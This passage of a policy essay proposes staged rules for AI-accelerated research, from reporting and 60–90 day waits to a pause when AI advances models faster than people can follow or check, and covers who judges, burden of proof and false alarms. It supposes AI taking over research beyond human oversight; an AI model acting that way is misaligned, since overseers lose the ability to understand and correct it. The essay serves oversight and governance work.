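| Middle | Outsiders find that overall progress is well above its old pace, mainly because of AI, while people still direct and check the work | A compulsory wait of 60–90 days, stronger security, rehearsed plans for a pause |
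| Late | AI takes research from an idea to a better model while people can no longer follow or check it, or each generation clearly speeds up the next | A pause in using such models to improve others, with a published test for resuming |

Google DeepMind's findings in October fit the early stage. METR's estimate for Anthropic that month, a doubling due mostly to AI, fits the middle stage. The estimate is uncertain, but it is strong enough to justify a wait of two or three months, which would be a moderate burden, but not a permanent ban.

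A compulsory wait should cover all the leading developers once any one of them reaches the middle stage. Otherwise only the company that measured itself most honestly would slow down, and the others would learn not to measure. The rule would sometimes delay a company whose research had not sped up, but that company would lose fairly little because it could keep using its previous model.

The late stage includes a loss of understanding because a test that measures only the pace of research, like Anthropic's July threshold, could miss AI taking over the research. Evaluators would need to follow a sample of research decisions and check whether the people responsible could explain them and had been able to reject them. If they could not, a pause would be justified even if research had not sped up.

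Casar has said he wants a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, and Reason reports that he thinks some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would be stronger if it used stages like these instead of the broader bill's list of traits. It could then require reporting and waiting periods now and reserve the ban for something that has not happened yet.

### Who should judge?

The company knows the most about its own research and has the strongest motive to find that no trigger has been met. Outside evaluators have less to gain, but they depend on the company for access and, as METR did at Anthropic, for permission to publish the evidence. A government agency could demand the evidence and enforce a decision, though it might lack experts or let current politics sway its decisions. Lifland and colleagues worry about this in the scheme they favour, because risk estimates are subjective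 enough for a hostile or incompetent government to misuse.

It makes sense for companies to take the measurements and for evaluators whom they can neither choose nor dismiss to check them. Khanna's bill moves in this direction by having auditors inside each company report directly to the agency. The agency would then decide whether a stage had been reached, publish its reasons with only narrow redactions, and allow an appeal. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replies that some contested judgements are unavoidable with present methods, but would still rather the government made them than the companies.

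The burden of proof should also shift from the agency to the developer as the stages advance. At the middle stage, the agency should have to show that AI is speeding up progress, because it is asking companies to bear a cost on incomplete evidence. Once people can no longer follow the research, the developer should have to show that continuing is safe. Casar makes a similar point about companies basing their promises on their own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

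### What would count as a false alarm?

The agency should say beforehand what would change its mind, because a quiet year after a pause would not show whether the alarm was justified. At the middle stage, the alarm would be false if evaluators later traced the faster progress to extra computing power or to models tuned for the benchmarks, or if AI's contribution turned out to be a single gain that didn't carry over to the next generation. The agency could reasonably end the wait if two assessments in a row showed progress back at its old pace while companies used their older models freely.

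A late alarm is harder to disprove because the pause stops the research that might show it was mistaken. Evaluators could instead give the paused models old research problems with known answers, and see whether staff could follow the work and catch errors planted in it. If staff reliably could, the agency would have been wrong about the loss of understanding, and the company could resume.
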